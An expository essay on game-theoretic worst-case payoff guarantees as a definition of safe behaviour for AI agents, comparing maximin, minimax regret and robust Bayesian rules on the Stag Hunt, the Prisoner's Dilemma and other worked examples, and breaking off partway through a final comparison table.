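# Worst-case payoff guarantees as a definition of safe behaviour for AI agents

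## Games, payoffs and what a guarantee promises

A worst-case payoff guarantee is a lower bound on an agent's payoff that holds whatever the other agents do. Mathematicians and statisticians have studied such bounds since the 1920s. They matter for artificial intelligence because a software agent may have to trade, negotiate or share a network with agents that its designer did not choose and cannot inspect. Those agents may be hostile, broken, badly built or pursuing unrelated aims. If the designer can prove that the agent's payoff stays above a certain figure in all these cases, it is fairly natural to call the agent safe.

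This idea can be turned into a rule in several ways. Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Under minimax regret, it minimises the largest amount by which its payoff could fall short of that from the best reply to what the others did. Under the robust Bayesian rule, it considers several forecasts of the others' behaviour and does as well as possible under the least favourable one. All three rules are described in the vocabulary of game theory.

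### Two example games

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, or for the person it acts for. A counterpart is any other player, whether hostile, indifferent or friendly, whose choices affect the agent's payoff. A table of payoffs, called a payoff matrix, fully describes a game with two players and a few actions each.

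In both games below, each player either cooperates or defects, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. The table gives the agent's payoff. The games are symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the counterpart's payoffs.

| | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 3/4 |
| Agent cooperates, counterpart defects | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defects, counterpart cooperates | 3/4 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/4 | 1/4 |

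In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together. Either can hunt hares instead, which gives a reasonably good payoff if only one does it and a bad one if both do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to keep silent (cooperate) or betray the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

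With these numbers, the games differ only in that 1 and 3/4 are swapped, which is enough to change how a sensible player reasons.

A best reply is an action that earns the most against a given choice by the counterpart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to both cooperation (it earns 1 rather than 3/4) and defection (1/4 rather than 0). An action is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the counterpart does, and sometimes better. A player with a dominant action does not need to guess what the counterpart will do. The Stag Hunt has no dominant action, because the best reply is to match the counterpart's choice.

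So in the Stag Hunt the agent has to estimate the probability q that its counterpart will cooperate. Its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is q if it cooperates and 3q/4 + (1 − q)/4 if it defects. The two are equal at q = 1/2. An agent that maximizes expected payoff should therefore cooperate only if it thinks its counterpart is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect.

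A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is for both to defect, at 1/4 each, although both would get 3/4 by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and so is mutual defection. (There is also one in which both players toss a fair coin.)

Both are general-sum games, meaning the players' payoffs need not cancel out and both players can gain. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one side wins, the other loses.

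### Why equilibrium is not a guarantee

Economists usually predict behaviour in games by looking for equilibria, but designing agents to follow equilibria is risky. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that cooperates because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium gets 0 if its counterpart defects, and the counterpart may defect because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The agent could have guaranteed itself 1/4 by defecting. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, make the general point that when players follow different equilibria, they can end up with less than they could have guaranteed themselves. Equilibrium reasoning also requires the agent to know its counterpart's payoffs, which is a demanding requirement when the counterpart is a stranger's software.

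In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) wanted to give an agent an action that secures a desired expected payoff "without relying on other agents' rationality", because machines fail and designers should assume as little as possible about the other agents. He says an equilibrium in dominant actions would also serve a designer well, but that such equilibria are rare.

### The minimax theorem

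A small example of John Harsanyi's, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss, shows how to find the largest payoff an agent can guarantee itself. The agent chooses a row of the table, the counterpart chooses a column, and the entries show only the agent's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the counterpart wants to minimise the agent's payoff and sees the agent's action before moving. It answers Top with Right, leaving the agent 0, and Bottom with Left, leaving the agent 1. The agent can therefore guarantee itself 1 by choosing Bottom. If the counterpart has to move first instead, the agent answers Left with Top for 3 and Right with Bottom for 2, so the counterpart can hold the agent down to 2 but no lower. A gap between 1 and 2 therefore remains when each player must choose a single action, without randomising.

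The agent can guarantee a higher expected payoff by randomizing. A mixed strategy is a lottery over actions, with probabilities that the player chooses. (A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.) Suppose the agent plays Top with probability 1/4 and Bottom with probability 3/4. Against Left it expects 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/2. Against Right it expects 3/4 × 2 = 3/2. It therefore expects 3/2 whatever the counterpart does, which is more than either row guarantees on its own. If the counterpart plays each column half the time, the agent expects 3/2 from either row, so it cannot guarantee itself more than 3/2. The most the agent can guarantee is thus equal to the least the counterpart can hold it to.

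John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always meet when each side has finitely many actions and both may randomize. Write s for a mixed strategy of the agent, t for one of the counterpart, and u(s, t) for the agent's expected payoff. His minimax theorem is the equation

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t).

The left side is the agent's security level, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself. The right side is the lowest expected payoff to which an opponent trying to minimize that payoff can limit the agent.

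Von Neumann had zero-sum games in mind. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) quotes his picture of two players tugging at a single number from opposite sides, one to make it large and the other to make it small. Most encounters between AI agents are not zero-sum, so it may not be obvious how the minimax theorem can help someone designing those agents.

The security level does not depend on what the counterpart wants. Harsanyi's game is general-sum, so the counterpart has payoffs of its own (1 and 2 in the top row, 4 and 0 in the bottom row), but the calculation above did not use them. To find out what it can secure against every possible reply, the agent treats the counterpart as if it wanted only to hurt the agent. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven explain, this amounts to replacing the real game with an imaginary zero-sum game, in which the agent keeps its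 payoffs and the counterpart receives their negatives. The theorem applies to the imaginary game, and the resulting number is a valid floor in the real one. It is also the highest possible floor, because a malicious counterpart could hold the agent to exactly that figure.

The example also shows how little an equilibrium strategy can protect an agent. In the equilibrium of Harsanyi's game, the agent plays Top with probability 4/5, the counterpart plays each column half the time, and the agent expects 3/2, the same as its security level. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a short proof that no Nash equilibrium gives a player less than its security level. At an equilibrium the agent is playing a best reply, which does at least as well as a maximin strategy would. But this result assumes that the counterpart also plays its equilibrium strategy. If the counterpart switches to Right, the agent's equilibrium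 strategy earns only 0.4. The counterpart loses nothing by switching, because both columns give it 8/5 against that strategy, so it might switch without being malicious or even careless.

### The fine print

A guarantee of this kind covers the expected payoff. An agent that plays Top a quarter of the time will sometimes meet Right and receive 0, and if the encounter happens only once, the average may be little help. The guarantee also assumes that the counterpart cannot see the result of the agent's random draw before it moves. The counterpart may know the probabilities, since they already allow for its worst reply. If it can also see the draw, mixing is useless and the guaranteed payoff in the example drops from 3/2 to 1.

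With several counterparts, Tennenholtz takes the agent's minimum payoff over every combination of their actions. In effect, the agent plans as if they had all united against it, which is a very pessimistic assumption.

The security level is the minimum payoff an agent can guarantee itself, and its actual payoff may be higher. An agent that defects in the Stag Hunt guarantees itself 1/4, but it gets 3/4 if its counterpart cooperates. Kjeldsen repeats the old complaint that minimax play is too defensive even in zero-sum games. The complaint is stronger in general-sum games, where the worst-case opponent would often have to lower its own payoff to hurt the agent. A Stag Hunt player that defects on a cooperator gives up 1/4 of a point. Some counterparts will do this anyway, out of malice or error or because they expected defection in return, but probably most will not. An agent that maximizes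 its security level need not believe that its counterparts want to harm it, but it will act much as if it did, so in the Stag Hunt it gives up the chance of a payoff of 1.

### Two senses of "safe"

In work on worst-case guarantees, an agent is "safe" if it, or the person it acts for, gets at least a stated payoff whatever the other players do. An agent can meet this definition and still harm others.

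Some authors define safety by harm to others. *Strongly-Typed Agents are Guaranteed to Interact Safely* (Balduzzi, 2017) calls an algorithm safe if it does not increase other agents' losses. Its agents learn by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting their choices slightly in whatever direction lowers their own loss. A game is safe in this sense if no agent's adjustment raises any other agent's loss. Balduzzi acknowledges that this is narrower than the concern with AI's risks to society.

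The two meanings of safety differ sharply in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the counterpart does, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1/4 and lowers the counterpart's payoff by 3/4. An agent that always defects therefore has the best payoff guarantee in the game but clearly fails Balduzzi's test. An agent that always cooperates spares its counterpart that loss but can end up with a payoff of 0. Proving that an agent is safe in the payoff sense is thus no evidence that it will avoid harming the agents it interacts with.

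The proof of a worst-case guarantee covers only the payoffs in the matrix. If the designer has left out something that the agent's owner cares about, such as privacy or reputation, the guarantee does not extend to it.

### Origins

Von Neumann presented his work on games in Göttingen in December 1926 and published the theorem in 1928. The statistician Abraham Wald then applied the idea to problems with no opponent. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald proposed in 1939 that a statistician without prior probabilities should choose the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, and he later described the statistician as playing a game against Nature. Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature were malevolent, though he did not think it was. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's 1950 book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and objected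 that the rule is far too pessimistic if loss means negative income. In some cases, no amount of evidence would then change what the statistician does. Savage instead measured loss as the shortfall from the best act for the true state of the world, a quantity economists now call regret.

The robust Bayesian rule came later, from a puzzle about betting. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability can account for this, since red and black in the second urn would both have to be less likely than one half. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) suggested that such a person has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so considers a whole set of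 them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if following this rule. They also connected the rule with Wald's criterion and distinguished it from Savage's regret.

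## Three definitions of safe behaviour, worked on one game

As before, s and t are mixed strategies of the agent and its counterpart, and u(s, t) is the agent's expected payoff. The maximin rule picks the strategy that attains the security level,

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t).

Under minimax regret, the agent minimizes its largest regret, or shortfall from the best reply:

minₛ maxₜ [maxᵣ u(r, t) − u(s, t)],

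where r ranges over all the strategies the agent could have used instead. If this comes to 2, then, as Halpern and Pass explain in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2013), the agent will come within 2 of the best it could have done had it known the counterpart's choice in advance. (This is regret over a single encounter. Researchers who study learning also add regret up over many rounds.)

If a strategy's largest regret is R, its expected payoff is never more than R below the security level. This is because the best reply to anything the counterpart does earns at least the security level, since the maximin strategy is one of the available replies. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, call a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case expected payoff is at most ε below the security level. By that definition, a regret minimizer whose largest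 regret is R is R-safe, but this is a weak guarantee if R is large.

A robust Bayesian agent starts from a belief set B, a collection of probability distributions over the counterpart's behaviour, none of which it is willing to rule out. It solves

maxₛ minᵦ u(s, β),

where β ranges over B. A belief about a single counterpart is a probability distribution over that counterpart's actions, which is the same kind of object as a mixed strategy. If B contains every distribution, the minimum therefore runs over every t and the agent is back to maximin. If B contains just one forecast, there is nothing to minimize over, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected payoff.

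A fourth rule combines regret with a belief set B. The agent picks the strategy that minimizes its highest expected regret across the beliefs in B. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, point out that this rule becomes Savage's minimax regret when B contains every possible belief and expected-payoff maximization when B contains only one. With a single belief, the agent's choice does not affect the expected payoff of the best reply, so minimizing expected regret selects the same strategy as maximizing expected payoff.

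According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. One such case is a game in which the best reply earns the same amount whatever the counterpart does, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. In most games the best reply earns more against some counterparts than against others, and the two rules can lead to different choices.

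### A forecast with some doubt attached

A designer who wants a robust Bayesian agent has to get the belief set from somewhere. A simple recipe, ε-contamination, takes one forecast t₀ of the counterpart's behaviour, trusts it with weight 1 − ε, and allows any behaviour at all with weight ε. The belief set is every distribution of the form (1 − ε)t₀ + εt. Since expected payoffs average in the same way as the beliefs do, the worst expected payoff over this set is

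(1 − ε) u(s, t₀) + ε minₜ u(s, t).

The agent is maximizing a weighted average of what it expects if the forecast is right and what it would get if the counterpart were out to hurt it. At ε = 0 it trusts the forecast completely and at ε = 1 it plays maximin. (This ε is a probability. The ε in "ε-safe" is an amount of payoff, and the two have nothing to do with each other beyond the letter.)

With several counterparts, the designer must also decide whether the doubt applies to the group or to each member separately. Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are two counterparts. Both may abandon the forecast together with probability 0.1 if the doubt applies to the group, but with probability 0.01 if it applies to each separately. Renou and Schlag show that equilibria built from the two kinds of set can differ sharply. A designer who worries about collusion, or about two agents that run the same faulty software,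 should probably apply the doubt to the group.

### The Stag Hunt

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates in the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs given earlier, it expects

- p + (3/4)(1 − p) = 3/4 + p/4 against a cooperator,
- (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 − p/4 against a defector.

The agent's payoff is lower against a defector for every p, so facing a defector is the worst case. That payoff falls as p rises, so a maximin agent sets p = 0, which means it always defects and guarantees itself 1/4.

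Regret is the gap between each line and the payoff from the best reply. Against a cooperator, the best reply earns 1, so the regret is 1 − (3/4 + p/4) = (1 − p)/4. Against a defector, the best reply earns 1/4, so the regret is p/4. The first falls with p and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 1/2. The agent therefore tosses a fair coin, and its largest regret is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for either action on its own. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, mention that it is easy to find examples where a mixed strategy has strictly lower regret than any pure one.

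Let q again be the probability that the counterpart cooperates. Averaging the two payoff lines gives

1/4 + q/2 + p(2q − 1)/4.

Whatever p is, this rises with q. So the worst belief in the set is the one with the lowest q, and the agent acts on that belief alone. It cooperates if the lowest q is above 1/2 and defects if it is below, the same threshold as for an agent with a single forecast.

Suppose the agent forecasts that its counterpart will cooperate with probability 90%. Under ε-contamination the lowest q is 0.9(1 − ε), which exceeds 1/2 as long as ε is below 4/9, so the agent can distrust its forecast quite a lot and still cooperate. With ε = 0.2, for instance, the lowest q is 0.72. Cooperating then has a worst expected payoff of 0.72 and defecting 0.61, so the agent cooperates.

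| Rule | What the agent does | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Defects | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Minimax regret | Cooperates half the time | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Robust Bayesian, lowest q above 1/2 | Cooperates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robust Bayesian, lowest q below 1/2 | Defects | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Two maximin agents earn 1/4 each, two regret minimizers earn 1/2 each on average, and two cooperators earn 1 each. The order reverses against a defector. The regret minimizer then expects only 1/8, half its security level, and the cooperating robust Bayesian gets nothing. The robust Bayesian guarantee holds for the beliefs in the set, which excludes certainty that the counterpart will defect whenever ε is less than 1.

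We can also compare the rules by the single belief that would lead to the same behaviour. A maximin agent acts as if it were certain that the counterpart will defect. Renou and Schlag show that, in games generally, a regret minimizer plays a best reply to the belief under which its regret is greatest. In the Stag Hunt that belief is q = 1/2, where the agent is indifferent between its actions.

With the 90% forecast, an agent that minimizes its worst expected regret over the belief set cooperates while ε is below 4/9, as the robust Bayesian does. Above 4/9, the belief set contains values of q on both sides of 1/2, and the regret minimizer tosses the coin. The robust Bayesian stops cooperating entirely at that threshold.

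Except for maximin, these results depend on the payoff for joint cooperation. If that payoff rises from 1 to 10 and nothing else changes, the maximin agent still defects, because a defector can still hold a cooperating agent to 0. It would defect even if the payoff were a million. The regret minimizer now cooperates with probability 37/38, about 97%, and the robust Bayesian cooperates as soon as its lowest q exceeds 1/38. Under these two rules, the agent weighs what it might lose against what it might gain, while a maximin agent in this game looks only at the loss.

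### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents don't cooperate because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, not because they are pessimistic. An agent that cooperates with probability p expects a payoff of 1 − p/4 against a cooperator and 1/4 − p/4 against a defector, so cooperating instead of defecting lowers its expected payoff by 1/4 in both cases.

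The maximin agent therefore sets p = 0. The regret minimizer does too, because its regret is p/4 whatever the counterpart does. The robust Bayesian's expected payoff is 1/4 + 3q/4 − p/4, which is highest at p = 0 for every q, so it defects whatever its belief set, even if it is certain that its counterpart will cooperate.

Halpern and Pass prove in general that if a player has dominant actions, those actions have zero regret and no other action does. Two agents following any of these rules earn 1/4 each when they could have earned 3/4 each. Switching from a pessimistic rule to a more hopeful one would not recover the difference, because it comes from the payoffs, but in the Stag Hunt a change of rule is enough to do so.

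### What the axioms trade away

Examples are of limited use for comparing the rules, because it is easy to build one that makes a favourite rule look good. Renou and Schlag, who favour minimax regret, offer two options, f and g, whose payoffs depend on which of three states of the world is the actual one. For an agent in a game, a state is a choice by the counterpart. Here n is any number above 4.

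| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | n | (n − 1)/2 |
| g | 1/n | 1 | n/2 |

When n = 100, f yields 0, 100 and 49.5 in states 1, 2 and 3, and g yields 0.01, 1 and 50. A maximin agent picks g, giving up 99 points in state 2 to gain a hundredth of a point in state 1. The largest regret is 1/2 for f and 99 for g, so a regret minimizer picks f. A robust Bayesian also picks f, even if it gives a weight of only 0.1% to a forecast that the three states are equally likely and allows any forecast for the other 99.9%.

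Decision theorists have also compared the rules through axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences that together single out one rule. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early example. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) restates his axioms in a form that makes the rules easy to compare. Maximin and minimax regret share most of the axioms. An agent following either rule ranks its options completely and consistently, prefers an option that pays more in every state, and keeps the same ranking however the states are labelled. If it is indifferent between two options, it likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one.

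Two further conditions separate the rules:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the agent ranks f above g does not depend on what other options are available.
- Independence: if the agent ranks f above g, it also ranks "f on heads, h on tails" above "g on heads, h on tails", for any h.

Maximin always satisfies the condition on irrelevant alternatives, but it satisfies independence only when h has the same payoff in every state. Minimax regret always satisfies independence, provided every option is mixed with h. Under minimax regret, the ranking of the existing options is guaranteed to stay the same when a new option is added only if the new option is not the unique best in any state.

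A variation on the Stag Hunt shows how maximin violates independence. Suppose the agent plays the Stag Hunt if a fair coin lands heads and receives a side payment if it lands tails. The side payment is 1 if the counterpart meant to defect and 0 if it meant to cooperate. A plan to cooperate on heads has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the counterpart intends. A plan to defect on heads has an expected payoff of 3/8 or 5/8, depending on the counterpart's intention. The maximin agent plans to cooperate because 1/2 is better than the worst case of 3/8. But if the coin lands heads, the agent can no longer receive the side payment and prefers to defect. Puppe and Schlag note that one can read independence as a form of consistency over time, and the maximin agent lacks that consistency here.

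Maximizing expected payoff under one belief satisfies both conditions, and few other rules do. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) recalls a theorem of Anscombe and Aumann that if an agent's ranking of options does not depend on which others are available, satisfies independence and meets a few routine conditions, then the agent is maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. An agent that refuses to commit to one distribution must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

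The indifference to labels, which the literature calls symmetry, keeps beliefs out of Milnor's framework because it forbids the agent to treat one state as likelier than another. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the robust Bayesian rule drop symmetry but keep the weak form of independence. Hayashi and Stoye developed corresponding axioms for regret. A small table can summarize the four rules.

| | Any belief allowed | Only beliefs in a set |
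|---|---|---|
| Ranking ignores the menu, independence fails | Maximin (Milnor) | Robust Bayesian (Gilboa and Schmeidler) |
| Ranking depends on the menu, independence holds | Minimax regret (Milnor, Stoye) | Regret over a belief set (Hayashi, Stoye) |

Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in the "bad" states is below every payoff in the "good" ones, a rule that ignores the bad states entirely also satisfies all the axioms. The Stag Hunt is such a case if the only possible payoffs are those in the matrix, because the agent gets 0 or 1/4 against a defector and 3/4 or 1 against a cooperator. Someone who accepts all of Milnor's axioms could therefore ignore the possibility of defection and cooperate. The characterization of minimax regret needs a similar overlap.

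### When someone else can add options

The menu dependence of minimax regret is well known. It raises a practical worry for an agent among strangers, because other parties often influence what options the agent has. For example, a trading partner can propose a new contract. Here are some new payoffs, with the counterpart choosing Left or Right.

| | Left | Right | Largest regret without h | Largest regret with h |
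|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| g | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| h | 9 | 0 | – | 5 |

Without h, the best available payoff is 5 in either column. Choosing f risks a regret of 3 against Right, and choosing g risks a regret of 2 against Left, so a regret-minimising agent limited to pure choices picks g. Adding h raises the best payoff against Left to 9. Against Left, the regret of g rises to 6 and the regret of f to 4, while h has a regret of 5 against Right. The agent now switches to f because of an option it does not take. A maximin agent picks g with or without h, since the worst payoffs are 2 for f, 3 for g and 0 for h.

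Halpern and Leung describe a similar case, in which a delivery robot has dropped a box of cupcakes. It can carry on, go back for new ones, or give up some payoff to check the damage. Under minimax regret, it checks. If it also has an option that doubles the gains and losses of carrying on, it carries on without checking.

A hostile counterpart could exploit this by offering h, which pays 9 if the counterpart plays Left, and then playing Right. The offer makes the agent switch from g to f, so the agent gets 2 instead of 5, and the counterpart never has to pay the 9. If h promises 11 instead of 9, the agent chooses h and gets nothing. Many ordinary scams similarly offer a large prize that depends on something the scammer controls.

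The problem remains when the agent can randomize. With only f and g available, the regret minimizer plays f with probability 2/5 and g with probability 3/5, and expects 3.8 against either column. When h is added, with its prize of 9, the regret minimizer drops f and plays h with probability 6/11, and its worst-case expected payoff falls to 25/11, about 2.3. A maximin agent can only benefit from new options, because it can always ignore them. Adding h raises its security level from 3.8 to 45/11, about 4.1. A robust Bayesian falls between the two. New options never change how it ranks the old ones, but if every belief in its set gives Left some minimum probability, it will still choose a new option that pays a big enough prize on Left.

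Minimizing regret does protect against a cruder trick, which is to add a dominated option, one that is worse than some existing option in every state. Gulko and Leung (2015) stress in *Maximin Safety* that this never changes anyone's regrets. To steer a regret minimizer, an attacker has to offer something that would be strictly the best choice in some state. This requirement protects the agent unless the counterpart chooses the state itself, because it can then make the offer and avoid any state where that option is best.

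Narrowing the belief set does not remove menu dependence either. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who minimizes regret and believes that her opponent will take a particular action with a probability between 0.25 and 1. She is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two.

Renou and Schlag know all this and say they do not find it disturbing, because experiments show that people's choices depend on the menu too. This is a rather weak defence of regret for software agents. People fall for scams, and a designer presumably wants the agent to do better. The evidence also does not fit minimax regret particularly well. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of subjects preferred a pen to $6 in cash, and 46% of another group did so when the experimenters added an uglier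 pen. The uglier pen is a dominated option, and under minimax regret adding a dominated option cannot change the choice.

A better reply is that the menu carries information. If h is available, an agent that picks g forgoes 6 points against Left, and it seems reasonable to count that. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses menu dependence, which violates the irrelevant-alternatives condition, to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the agent cannot reduce to a single probability. Regret theorists can also point out that maximin is itself flawed, because it violates independence.

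Both faults can lead an agent to abandon its plans. In another of Halpern and Leung's examples, a diner is allergic to either MSG or basil and does not know which. The plan with the lowest regret is to go to a Chinese restaurant and order plain rice. Once the diner is there, the Italian restaurant is no longer an option, which changes the regrets, and the diner orders the stir-fry instead. Halpern and Leung cite Epstein and Le Breton's result that, under minimal assumptions, essentially every rule other than expected-utility maximization has this problem, so the problem does not count against regret in particular. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that avoids the problem.

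None of these replies deals with a counterpart that adds options in bad faith. Before the agent meets anyone, a designer could fix the list of options used to measure its regret. Later offers would then not change how the agent ranks its original options, but the agent would no longer be minimizing regret over the options it actually has.

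## Proofs about single encounters: what worst-case play costs

A maximin agent plays as if its counterpart were an enemy, though most of the counterparts it meets will not be. Several theorems quantify how much payoff the agent loses through this caution in a single encounter. Depending on the game, the loss ranges from nothing to almost the whole payoff, and some of the reassuring results depend largely on comparing maximin play with an undemanding standard.

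### When the guarantee equals an equilibrium payoff

Tennenholtz compares the security level with what the agent would get in a Nash equilibrium. His cleanest result concerns games with two players and two actions each, in which neither player has a dominated action and a player's two actions never give that player the same payoff against the same opposing action. If the agent's maximin strategy gives both actions positive probability, its security level equals its payoff in one of the game's equilibria.

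He proves this by calculating both numbers. If the agent's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, both come to

(ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d).

There is also a short proof that the maximin and equilibrium payoffs are equal. Every game of this kind has an equilibrium in which both players randomize. In that equilibrium, the counterpart mixes its columns so that both rows earn the agent the same amount, V, because otherwise the agent would play only the better row. Every strategy the agent could use therefore earns V against that mix. A mixed maximin strategy earns the same amount, v, against either column, because otherwise the agent could raise its minimum by shifting probability between the rows. It therefore earns v against every mix of the columns, including the equilibrium mix, so v = V.

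This argument makes the theorem less comforting, since the guarantee matches the agent's equilibrium payoff partly because the equilibrium is so bad for the agent. The counterpart is not trying to hurt the agent, but it happens to play the same mixed strategy that a malicious opponent would choose. The maximin strategy earns v against every counterpart, so an agent that plays it cannot do better even when the counterpart is friendly.

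One of the textbook games that Hargreaves Heap and Seven list shows how much worst-case play can lower an agent's payoff. Both players get 4 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. A maximin agent picks A with probability 1/3 and expects 4/3 whatever its counterpart does, which is also its payoff in the equilibrium where both randomize. But the game has two better equilibria, one where both players get 4 and one where both get 2. Against a counterpart that always picks A, the maximin agent expects only a third of the 4 it would get by always picking A too.

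The theorem does not cover games in which the maximin strategy is a single action. Tennenholtz gives an example with only one equilibrium, in which the agent gets 52, while the most the agent can guarantee itself is 50. In the Stag Hunt, the guarantee of 1/4 matches the agent's payoff in only the worst of the three equilibria.

### Unprofitable games

Harsanyi called a game unprofitable if its equilibrium gives the players no more than they could have guaranteed themselves. His game with the rows Top and Bottom is unprofitable because the agent's equilibrium payoff and guaranteed payoff are both 3/2, and the counterpart's are both 8/5.

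Harsanyi thought it more rational to play maximin in such games. Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In Aumann's example, each player expects 3 from either the equilibrium or the maximin strategy. The row player's maximin strategy always earns 3, but the equilibrium strategy can earn as little as 2 if the other player deviates from equilibrium.

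The usual defence of equilibrium is that two maximin players could each do better if they knew what the other was doing. In Harsanyi's game, a counterpart that expects the agent to play maximin should always choose Left, which earns it 13/4 instead of 8/5. The agent's best reply would then be Top, the counterpart's reply to that would be Right, and so on. This reasoning stops only at the equilibrium. That is a serious objection to maximin if the aim is to predict what two well-informed players will do. It matters less to the designer of a single agent, because an agent playing maximin gets 3/2 whatever the counterpart chooses. Hargreaves Heap and Seven cite an experiment by Morgan and Sefton in which subjects sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium.

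### Pricing safety with many agents

For larger games, Tennenholtz introduces a measure of how much payoff an agent gives up by playing safe. A strategy is C-competitive if it guarantees the agent at least 1/C of its payoff in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for it. The definition applies to a family of games with more and more players. The agent must use the same strategy however many players there are, and the ratio has to hold only in the limit. If C = 1, the agent gives up nothing by this measure.

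In his main example, load balancing, each of n agents sends a message over one of two lines. A message on the fast line is worth X divided by the number of agents using that line, and a message on the slow line is worth αX divided by the number using it, with α between 1/2 and 1. In equilibrium the agents split between the lines so that every message is worth roughly the same, about (1 + α)X/n.

A cautious agent can choose the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line otherwise. If F agents end up on the fast line and S on the slow one, it expects about

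αX/(1 + α) × (1/F + 1/S).

Crowding one line empties the other, so the worst the other agents can do is split evenly. The agent then expects about 4αX/((1 + α)n). Dividing this by the equilibrium payoff gives 4α/(1 + α)², which is smallest at α = 1/2, where it equals 8/9. The strategy is therefore 9/8-competitive. If the slow line can be arbitrarily slow, the agent should ignore it whenever α is below 1/3, and it can still guarantee 3/4 of the Nash payoff.

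An agent gives up little by playing safe here because the other agents have little power to harm it. Even if they all conspired against it, they could only take up room on the lines.

The guarantee is weaker in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose there are n bidders, whose valuations of the item are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with valuation v bids (1 − 1/n)v and expects a profit of vⁿ/n. Tennenholtz assumes that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, so the worst the others can do is bid their full valuations. A bid of b then wins with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and a winning bid earns v − b. The expected profit, (v − b)bⁿ⁻¹, is highest at b = (1 − 1/n)v, which guarantees the agent a fraction (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ of the equilibrium profit. This fraction is 1/2 with two bidders and falls towards 1/e, about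 37%, as the number of bidders grows.

A malicious bidder could ignore its own valuation, outbid the agent every time and leave it with nothing. The 37% figure therefore holds only against bidders that avoid paying more than the item is worth to them, and it also depends on the distribution of valuations.

The safe bid in this auction is the same as the equilibrium bid. An agent that plays safe therefore earns the full equilibrium profit on average if the others bid as expected, although it can guarantee only a fraction of that profit.

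### Guaranteed and realized payoffs

Hargreaves Heap and Seven build their case for maximin on this gap. Economists often defend equilibrium play on the ground that it never pays less than the security level, but two maximin players who meet may both get more than that level too. Their main example is a symmetric game with three actions. These are the agent's payoffs:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
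| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The only equilibrium strategy plays x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The maximin strategy avoids x, because its payoff can be 0, and plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. The minimax regret strategy, which is not part of the comparison, plays x, y and z with probabilities 4/32, 17/32 and 11/32.

| Strategy | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff against a copy of itself |
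|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2.5 | 5.75 |
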